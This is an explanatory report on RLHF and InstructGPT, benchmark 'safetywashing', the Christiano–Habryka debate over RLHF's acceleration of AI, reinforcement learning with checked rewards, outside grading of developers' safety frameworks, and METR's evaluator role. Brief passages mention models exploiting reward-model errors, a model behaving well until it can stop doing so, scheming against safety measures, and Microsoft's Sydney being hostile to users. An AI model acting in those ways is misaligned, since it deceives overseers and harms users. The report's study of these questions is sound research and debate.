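If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split, and if the scores differ by 1.1, it predicts that 75 percent of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. Training minimises the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the contractor's actual choice. With a gap of 1.1, the loss is 0.29 if the contractor chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.39 if they chose the other one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs of answers.

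The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. OpenAI's predicted about 72 percent of the contractors' choices, roughly as often as the contractors agreed with one another. A model trained only to score well would learn to exploit the errors. The last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximise

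reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 20 times as likely to give a particular answer, the penalty is 0.3. OpenAI's final version also rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary web text well, so that it would not lose other skills.

Without that addition, the ideal new model would multiply the old probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the old model gave two answers equally often and three people in four prefer one of them, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. If β is 0.5, the new model would favour the preferred answer by about nine to one. An answer that the old model would almost never have given stays rare unless its reward is very high. In theory, then, the method mostly changes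 how often a model does things that it could already do.

### What OpenAI gained and lost

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85 percent of comparisons. It still won 71 percent when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes.

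InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". Adding the web-text term removed much of the loss and raised the passage-ending score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores still lagged.

The test results differed from the contractors' judgments partly because the tests did not match how customers used the model. About 57 percent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 percent were for classification and question answering, the tasks that public tests usually cover.

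Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such improvements as a "compute-equivalent gain". A gain of 5 means that a developer would have needed five times as much computing power to reach the same performance by ordinary training alone. For InstructGPT they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many. They based these estimates on published results rather than new experiments, and they have little confidence in any single one. Even so, such a wide gap between tasks suggests that the method mainly let people reach abilities that GPT-3 already had.

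Training on human preferences also took little computing power. By OpenAI's figures, the two rounds of training for the largest InstructGPT used 1.8 percent as much as training GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues put the figure at 0.31 percent. Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, concluded that the method improved helpfulness more than making a model 100 times larger, and that investing in alignment was then better value for OpenAI's customers than training bigger models.

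The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers when it had to work from a supplied text, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When researchers asked for respectful language, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and when researchers asked for toxic language, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. The training process had encouraged this, since contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user first. They were told to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

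### Safety tests that reward capability

A company can advertise its work as safety work whether it has made its model more polite or merely trained a bigger one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tried to measure how often the two are confused.

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted mix of those results that best separates the models. This mix accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the results, and they used it as a single capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, with higher results always meaning safer. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative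 correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Converses well, with language models as judges | 78.7% |
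| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests in the paper tracked capability closely, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. This comparison slightly favours the paper's argument, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a composite of many tests than with any one of them.

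Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer can raise its "alignment" results without making anything safer. This is a strong objection to using such results as evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence about preference-based training itself, because the correlations compare different models. They could arise because people like answers from more capable models, even if training on preferences added no capability. Isolating the effect of the training requires comparing one model before and after it, as OpenAI did. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and model size can't explain that gain because the two had the same size and design.

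*Safetywashing* contains one roughly before-and-after comparison, between base models and chat models, which are base models that have had further training. Calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in the chat models. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Developers use several techniques to turn a base model into a chat model, so preference-based training may not account for the whole increase.

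The paper also suggests that capability work gets called safety research because colleagues tend to accept that label for whatever a safety team publishes, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their projects in terms that funders like. If many applicants do this, safety funders are paying for some research that developers would gladly have funded themselves.

### Christiano's defence and the $10 billion reply

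Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He published a defence of that work at the beginning of 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched.

He mainly argues that the method was a necessary step. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in how such training might eventually fail. He expected it might fail badly, since people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a model could behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need much of the same technology. Researchers can also learn more about a model that misleads its judges by building one than by speculating about it.

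Christiano thought RLHF did little harm by speeding up AI progress. In a passage that Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes and attacks, he wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that companies could do nearly as well by having models imitate good answers, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it. He also thought that if nobody did, people would go on underestimating AI's abilities for longer, and progress would then come more abruptly.

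He asked researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure, and warned against treating progress on the method as progress on alignment. He did not claim that all such research is good for safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs one of the field's main discussion forums, replied under the post that he was "very confused". He thought preference-based training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He said he had been warning people for two years that the method would remove an obstacle to selling AI.

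Christiano answered that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. He said the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by GPT-4 at the latest. He thought a version that imitated good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

The two then found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside Google and Microsoft, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. His $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16. Habryka credited preference-based training with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so by his figures the method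 brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI on this method and on early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. His estimate covers only his own contribution, so it doesn't conflict with a larger figure for the method as a whole.

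These are guesses by two well-informed people, with no data behind the number of weeks. There is some evidence on whether imitation works nearly as well. In 73 percent of comparisons in OpenAI's own tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had learned only by imitation. That is a clear advantage, though we can't tell from a preference rate whether the weaker product would have sold.

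Two later products allow a rougher comparison. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and used preference-based training for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano considered the successor only modestly better, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was hostile to some users. Habryka took this as a sign of what a company gets without preference-based training. But outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since other models without preference-based training did not have all of its faults.

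Researchers may have advanced capabilities more by scaling up language models so they could use preference-based training than by the training itself. Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI, later said in a conversation with Anthropic's other founders that researchers scaled up language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for preference-based training. Another founder added that the safety team also wanted to forecast where AI was heading. Christiano thinks the strongest case against the safety researchers' record is their part in training large language models, and that preference-based training matters much less.

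### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano's defence depends heavily on what would have happened without him and his colleagues. If another team would have produced the same method six months later, the safety researchers are responsible for at most six months of its effects.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejects this reasoning in an article. It argues that markets adopt good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and few customers were pressing them. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step to get better answers. A small group around a text game called AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread and developers began training models to use it. Conjecture thinks this delay slowed progress considerably. The example also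 counts against Christiano's worry about sudden jumps, because uncovering what existing models can do itself advances AI.

Conjecture also argues that a small early advance can bring catastrophe significantly closer, because AI progress is exponential. Exponential growth alone does not imply this. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1 percent. Every later level of capability then arrives about five days sooner, whether it is one doubling away or ten. For the time saved to grow, the discovery must also raise the rate of growth, for instance by attracting investors. Conjecture's argument therefore depends on something like Habryka's claim about ChatGPT being true.

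Its other objection still holds despite this calculation. If every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration because it is small, the accelerations add up. A hundred researchers who each brought powerful AI forward by four days would together bring it forward by more than a year.

Habryka and Christiano also argued about who else might have done the work. Habryka pointed out that no developer focused on capabilities had built its own preference-based training system in the year and a half or more between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from the same OpenAI team. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who wanted to make useful things and would have developed the method anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided the method if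 someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation.

The absence of a rival system favours Habryka, but less than it seems to. Other companies could read OpenAI's papers, and they had little reason to invent what a competitor was about to publish. Plans that predate those papers would be better evidence. For example, if Google's product teams proposed in 2018 to train a chatbot on users' ratings, the safety researchers probably saved the industry little time. OpenAI could help answer the commercial question by releasing any trials it ran of a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues.

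### Replacing the human judge

Much of the argument from 2023 concerned chatbots. Since then, developers have greatly improved models' mathematics and programming with a related technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer by comparing it with a known solution or running the model's code through tests, and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this technique as the dominant way of further training language models to reason.

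According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the technique keeps the objective of preference-based training but replaces the reward model. The formula for the ideal result therefore still applies when developers keep the penalty for drifting from the original model, though some omit it. If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts before training and β is 0.2, the ideal trained model solves it in 60 percent. Training cannot help, even in this ideal case, if the original model had no chance of solving the problem.

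In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether real training has the same limitation. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but base models without this training caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

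Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these hardest problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't create new kinds of it, and that it makes some rare solutions disappear. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did add new reasoning patterns.

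*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small share of word choices accounted for most of a trained model's improvement. A small base model solved 10.0 percent of competition problems on the first attempt, and a trained version solved 19.3 percent. The researchers let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's most likely next word wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 percent of the text and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 percent. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent.

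If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so ordinary training teaches the model nothing. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success in a batch of 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training therefore stalls on exactly the problems that call for new ways of reasoning, and that a suitable sequence of training problems can overcome this and give models new abilities. Yue and colleagues also expected that longer training and practice with multi-step tasks might extend models' abilities further. Their experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues used openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what a frontier developer could achieve with far more computing power.

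Even if the training only draws out abilities the base model already has, it can matter a great deal for the AI race. A base model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but that is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer. A customer who wants working software doesn't want to sort through 256 attempts. Training the model to give the right answer on the first attempt turns its ability into a product, much as InstructGPT did for following instructions.

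Neither Christiano nor Habryka included reasoning models in their estimates, so both estimates look incomplete. It is unclear how much training reasoning models on automatic rewards depended on the earlier work with human preferences. The two techniques share an objective, and OpenAI's experience of training large models on human preferences presumably helped with the newer technique. But researchers had trained game-playing programs on automatic rewards for years before ChatGPT, so they might have tried the same with mathematics even if nobody had collected human preferences.

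### Who wanted to know

OpenAI and Anthropic would dislike the conclusion that a celebrated piece of safety research mainly accelerated AI. Several of Anthropic's founders helped develop the research, and both companies use their safety records to recruit. Christiano, who did this work at OpenAI, had his own reputation at stake. Coefficient Giving has a milder interest, since its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board while Christiano was doing the work.

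Even so, the question was debated openly. A leading developer of the method defended it in public, answered his critics at length and revised his estimates. OpenAI's own paper reported both the commercial advantage and the drop in test scores. Davidson was working at Coefficient when his team produced the figure most useful to the critics, an estimate that the method was worth a 3,900-fold increase in computing power. A funder that wanted to protect the method's reputation would probably not have let a staff member publish that estimate.

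Davidson and colleagues also came closest to being paid to measure how much the method contributed to capabilities. They covered it as one of more than a dozen techniques, in a study of what cheap improvements mean for forecasting and regulation. They did not ask how much investment the method attracted or when somebody else would have invented it. The figures for those questions come from a discussion under a blog post.

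Researchers at universities and at companies such as Meituan, where several of Zhang's co-authors work, have run many experiments on whether the newer technique, training with checked rewards, adds ability or draws out ability the model already had. That question is easier to answer, because anyone with enough computing power can train an open model and test it before and after. Nobody can rerun 2022 without ChatGPT to measure the effect of training on human preferences. This difference is enough to explain why researchers have tested the first question but only guessed at the second, and no critic has pointed to a refused grant or a blocked paper that would suggest another reason.

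## Outside ratings of developers' safety frameworks

Outsiders can judge a developer's safety framework directly because the document is public, which they can't do with the effects of preference-based training. A developer could lose recruits, customers or credibility with regulators over a bad grade, so the question is unwelcome, but nobody needs a company's permission to study it.

Four projects have graded developers' safety work or designed criteria for grading it. On the website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman, working alone, scored companies' efforts to prevent extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a twice-yearly report card, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve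 companies' frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organisation GovAI, provides criteria for others to apply.

### What a framework contains

Frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, which Alaga and colleagues define as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They typically have four parts. The first describes how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice build a pathogen. The second sets out tests for such an ability and the threshold that would count as a warning. The third lists the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses that threshold, sometimes including a halt to training or release. The fourth assigns responsibility for decisions, checks and disclosure to outsiders.

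Stelling and colleagues hold frameworks to a stricter standard, adapted from aviation, nuclear power and banking. They want each company to state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then to derive pairs of thresholds from it, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work. For example, a company might write that if a model enables novices to complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, its filters must stop 99 percent of expert attempts to get that help. If the filters stop only 95 percent, the company has to wait, and anyone could later check whether it did.

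Real frameworks are seldom this exact. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed.

### From a document to a grade

The basic procedure is simple:

1. The grader chooses criteria, such as whether the company has an executive in charge of risk.
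2. For each criterion, the grader looks for evidence and gives a score. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 percent for that executive because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Microsoft got 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median company got zero.
3. The grader decides how much each criterion should count.
4. The grader multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

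The projects differ at every step.

| Project | What it grades | Criteria | Scores | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Practices of seven companies | Weighted criteria in seven categories | July 2025: Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI 3%, Microsoft 3%, DeepSeek 1% | One person |
| Future of Life Institute | Practices of nine companies | 37 indicators in six domains, with no fixed weights inside a domain | July 2026: Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, Z.ai D−, Alibaba Cloud D−, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | Institute staff and seven outside reviewers |
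| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks of twelve companies | 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions | December 2025: from Anthropic's 34% to Cohere's 8%, with a median of 18% | Six authors |
| Alaga and colleagues | Any framework | Seven criteria with 21 indicators, no weights | None for real companies | Three authors |

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its scores in the table are not the newest.

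Because SaferAI grades only the document, a company could score well with a good framework that it ignores. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute also look at conduct, including which tests a company ran and what safety research it published. Alaga and colleagues ask whether a company is likely to keep its promises. Their criteria cover how hard the commitments are to meet, whether staff have reasons to comply, and whether the people in charge of safety can resist the product team. A demanding framework can therefore gain points for credibility but lose some for feasibility. The rubric has no weights, so the grader decides which matters more.

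SaferAI's method is the easiest to check because SaferAI published a score, quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion. It also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Up to that score, this is a good reply to the complaint that the criteria demand the impossible, because some competitor has already made each of the commitments involved. The gap was widest in governance, where copying the best practices would score 75 percent, compared with the median company's 20 percent.

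The institute relies more on judgement. Its staff collect evidence and send it to the reviewers, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer gives letter grades in the domains they know best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the domain scores. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or a few who disagreed sharply.

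Anthropic came first in all three sets of scores, but the scores are not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. Trager works with GovAI, where the rubric originated.

The projects are also funded differently. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced the site in April 2024 and described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". GovAI is a Coefficient grantee. The Future of Life Institute relied on volunteers for its reviews, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) puts the institute's staff at 35 or more. A reader would need the donor lists of the institute and SaferAI to know whether either would risk losing funding by offending Coefficient.

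A rater can also have a reason to be harsh. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for stronger protections against AI, and failing grades help that campaign.

### How much the weights matter

A third-party copy of AI Lab Watch, current as of July 13, 2025, preserves the scores and weights behind its totals. "Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while working against the developer's safety measures.

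| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing models' dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing harm from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
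| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

On information sharing and planning alone, whether Anthropic or DeepMind ranks higher depends on how the two categories are weighted. If they count equally, Anthropic averages (35 + 14) / 2 = 24.5 and DeepMind averages (13 + 26) / 2 = 19.5. If planning counts double, Anthropic averages (35 + 2 × 14) / 3 = 21.0 and DeepMind averages (13 + 2 × 26) / 3 = 21.7. DeepMind leads when planning counts more than about 1.8 times as much as information sharing. Stein-Perlman gave planning slightly less weight than information sharing, and with his weights Anthropic leads on these two categories by 26.0 to 18.6.

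Someone who thinks sharing information is easy and planning for dangerous AI is hard could reasonably prefer the second calculation, while someone who thinks plans are worthless until outsiders can check them could prefer the first.

The overall ranking depends much less on the weights. For DeepMind to catch up with Anthropic, planning would have to make up about 39 percent of the total instead of 6, if the other categories kept their relative weights. DeepMind also leads on scheming and security, but Anthropic would stay narrowly ahead even if planning, scheming and security all counted four times as much relative to the rest. Critics of the result would do better to challenge the criteria or the individual scores than the weights.

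In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that introduced the 2025 version, Stein-Perlman himself wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37 percent, or even 100 percent, would mean. That question is harder to answer for AI Lab Watch than for SaferAI, which can at least show how far a company is from copying its peers.

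### Disclosure and missing context

Detailed public replies from the developers to their grades are hard to find. But a company with a poor grade could make two fair objections, and the raters concede much of both.

One criticism is that outside ratings reward companies for disclosure when they should reward safety. AI Lab Watch's scores partly support this. The categories for boosting safety research and sharing information on risks carried 22 percent of the weight but supplied about 45 percent of Anthropic's total score. These points reward more than good publicity, since publishing a safety method helps other companies use it. But Anthropic could have earned them while doing little to secure its own models.

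Similarly, one of the ten indicators the Future of Life Institute uses to grade information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company might refuse to endorse the call for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests its models.

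Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C− in the domain that relies most on tests of the models themselves, while Meta got a D−. Meta still finished ahead of them overall because it did better on risk assessment, frameworks, governance and information sharing, where graders depend more on what a company has published. The comparison is rough because the domain that relies most on model tests also covers privacy and military work. Disclosure doesn't explain the order at the top, which stays the same without the information sharing grade. The other five published grades average 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind.

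The other objection is that outsiders lack context. The Future of Life Institute does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this, with good reason: a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. The institute accepts that it often can't tell a company with weak safety practices from one that keeps quiet about strong ones. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

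A critic at the Center for AI Safety raised the same problem with the first version of AI Lab Watch. The site rated young companies above the big technology firms on security, though the big firms had spent years protecting cloud systems for their customers. The critic also objected that the site gave companies twice as many points for having someone work on supervising advanced models as for attacking their own models to find faults, and that it seemed to penalise any release of model weights. Stein-Perlman disputed some of the facts but agreed that his treatment of open models was flawed. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in 2025.

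To supply missing context, the institute sends each company a survey about topics such as whistleblower protections and tests on models used only inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 survey. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one, and its grade fell from D to F. The survey also asks about outside evaluators' financial ties to the company, so a developer can't count a contractor that depends on it financially as an independent check.

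Alaga and colleagues go further and argue that graders should penalise opacity. If two people can read the same commitment and disagree about what the company has promised, nobody can establish whether it kept the promise. This justifies a low grade for a company that discloses little, as long as readers take the grade as a measure of how much reason they have to trust the company and don't conclude that its models are more dangerous than a more open rival's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

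SaferAI's 2025 paper has the opposite weakness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a framework contained a commitment rather than how good the commitment was, and that companies may not do what they have written. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that commitments are missing than a high score is that a company is safe.

### The end of AI Lab Watch

The Future of Life Institute dates AI Lab Watch's last update to September 15, 2025. Stein-Perlman had also started a second site, which checked whether the results of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities supported the companies' conclusions. In AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, almost no other analysis of this kind existed. The second site was last updated on September 1. When one person moved on, the field lost a scorecard and much of the outside scrutiny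 of those tests. In 2026 the institute still used his record of companies' safety research, but it had to add newer research to the record.

Stein-Perlman does not appear to have explained publicly why he stopped. His forum profile now describes his work as research on priorities for philanthropists concerned with the long-term future, and lists AI Lab Watch as past work. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that he thought the new work more useful and that keeping the site current was too much for one person with no budget, since it meant reading everything that seven companies published about safety.

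While the site was active, Stein-Perlman argued online with someone about whether the field discourages criticism of developers. His opponent thought it did, and blamed people's hopes of working at the companies and the share of the field's money that the companies and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) controlled. Stein-Perlman replied that he was "pretty sure" Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the companies. He said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about his site, though he recognised that those who disliked it might not have told him. He agreed that people often avoid criticising the companies in public because they fear the consequences for themselves or their organisations.

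His opponent suggested that the site was well received because it didn't threaten the companies much, least of all Anthropic, which had the top score. A scorecard with Anthropic on top is easier for Anthropic's shareholders to like than an argument that the whole system of voluntary frameworks is inadequate. But the 2025 scorecard was unflattering even to the winner, which scored 27 percent overall and 3 percent for preparing against scheming models.

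Nothing in this record suggests that a funder or developer shut the project down. The most useful missing fact is whether Stein-Perlman ever asked Coefficient for money to continue, or to hire someone who could. If he did and Coefficient refused, its written reasons would be worth reading. If he never asked, the case is better evidence of how the field treats maintenance work than of interference. GovAI published both the rubric and Williams and Freund's analysis of Anthropic's framework, which also counts against a general refusal to fund such criticism. Still, Alaga and colleagues illustrated their rubric only with invented grades for five hypothetical frameworks, which an institute can publish without telling any company that it has failed.

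### From reputation to law

The Future of Life Institute hopes that public grades will create pressure on companies to improve. Of the eight companies it graded in both its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta received a higher grade the second time, while four fell and three stayed the same. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, so small changes may mean little. But its reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and Anthropic kept first place despite its February 2026 revision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

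Three states have passed laws on the safety practices of large AI developers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

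These laws ensure that raters will have documents to grade, even if a company would rather stop publishing them. They could also make the documents vaguer. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. To protect the company, a lawyer would replace "we will pause if filters stop fewer than 99 percent of attempts" with "we may consider a pause where appropriate". Most frameworks already contain vague wording like this. Outside raters can discourage it by giving vague frameworks lower marks, so ratings may be more useful now that California can fine developers for violating their frameworks.

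Regulators will need similar skills. Alaga and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments should start learning to judge frameworks before the law required it. An official can check a framework against a list if the law prescribes its contents, but if the law requires only that a company keep risk acceptable, the official must decide whether the company's safeguards would work. That judgment is close to the one graders make when they use the rubric to assess credibility.

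Audits address the problem of missing context. Alaga and colleagues proposed them as one way to apply their rubric, with auditors who can read confidential records and interview key staff. An auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests it described or gave its safety team the computing power it promised. But a company with an undemanding framework can easily pass an audit that covers only whether it followed that framework, so somebody would still have to grade the framework itself.

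Demand for auditors may arrive well before 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Two of the three main AI bills in Congress would also rely on independent organisations to verify developers' work, and none of the three would override stronger state laws.

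If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient that Stein-Perlman never had. If a firm gives Anthropic a failing audit, Anthropic may not hire it again, and OpenAI may hesitate to hire it too. A state could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. It could also require developers to publish enough of each audit for SaferAI or the Future of Life Institute to compare the findings with the developer's safety framework.

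## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute can grade companies only on what they find out from outside. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access at a developer, can also read internal records and question the people who wrote them. But the company decides whether to let the evaluator in and on what terms. The best-documented example is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026.

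### METR and its donors

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It tests models, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. It began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It also developed an early version of the idea behind safety frameworks.

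METR used to deny that it was an auditor. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's statement that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should consider either model audited.

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. The donors it names include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one developer.

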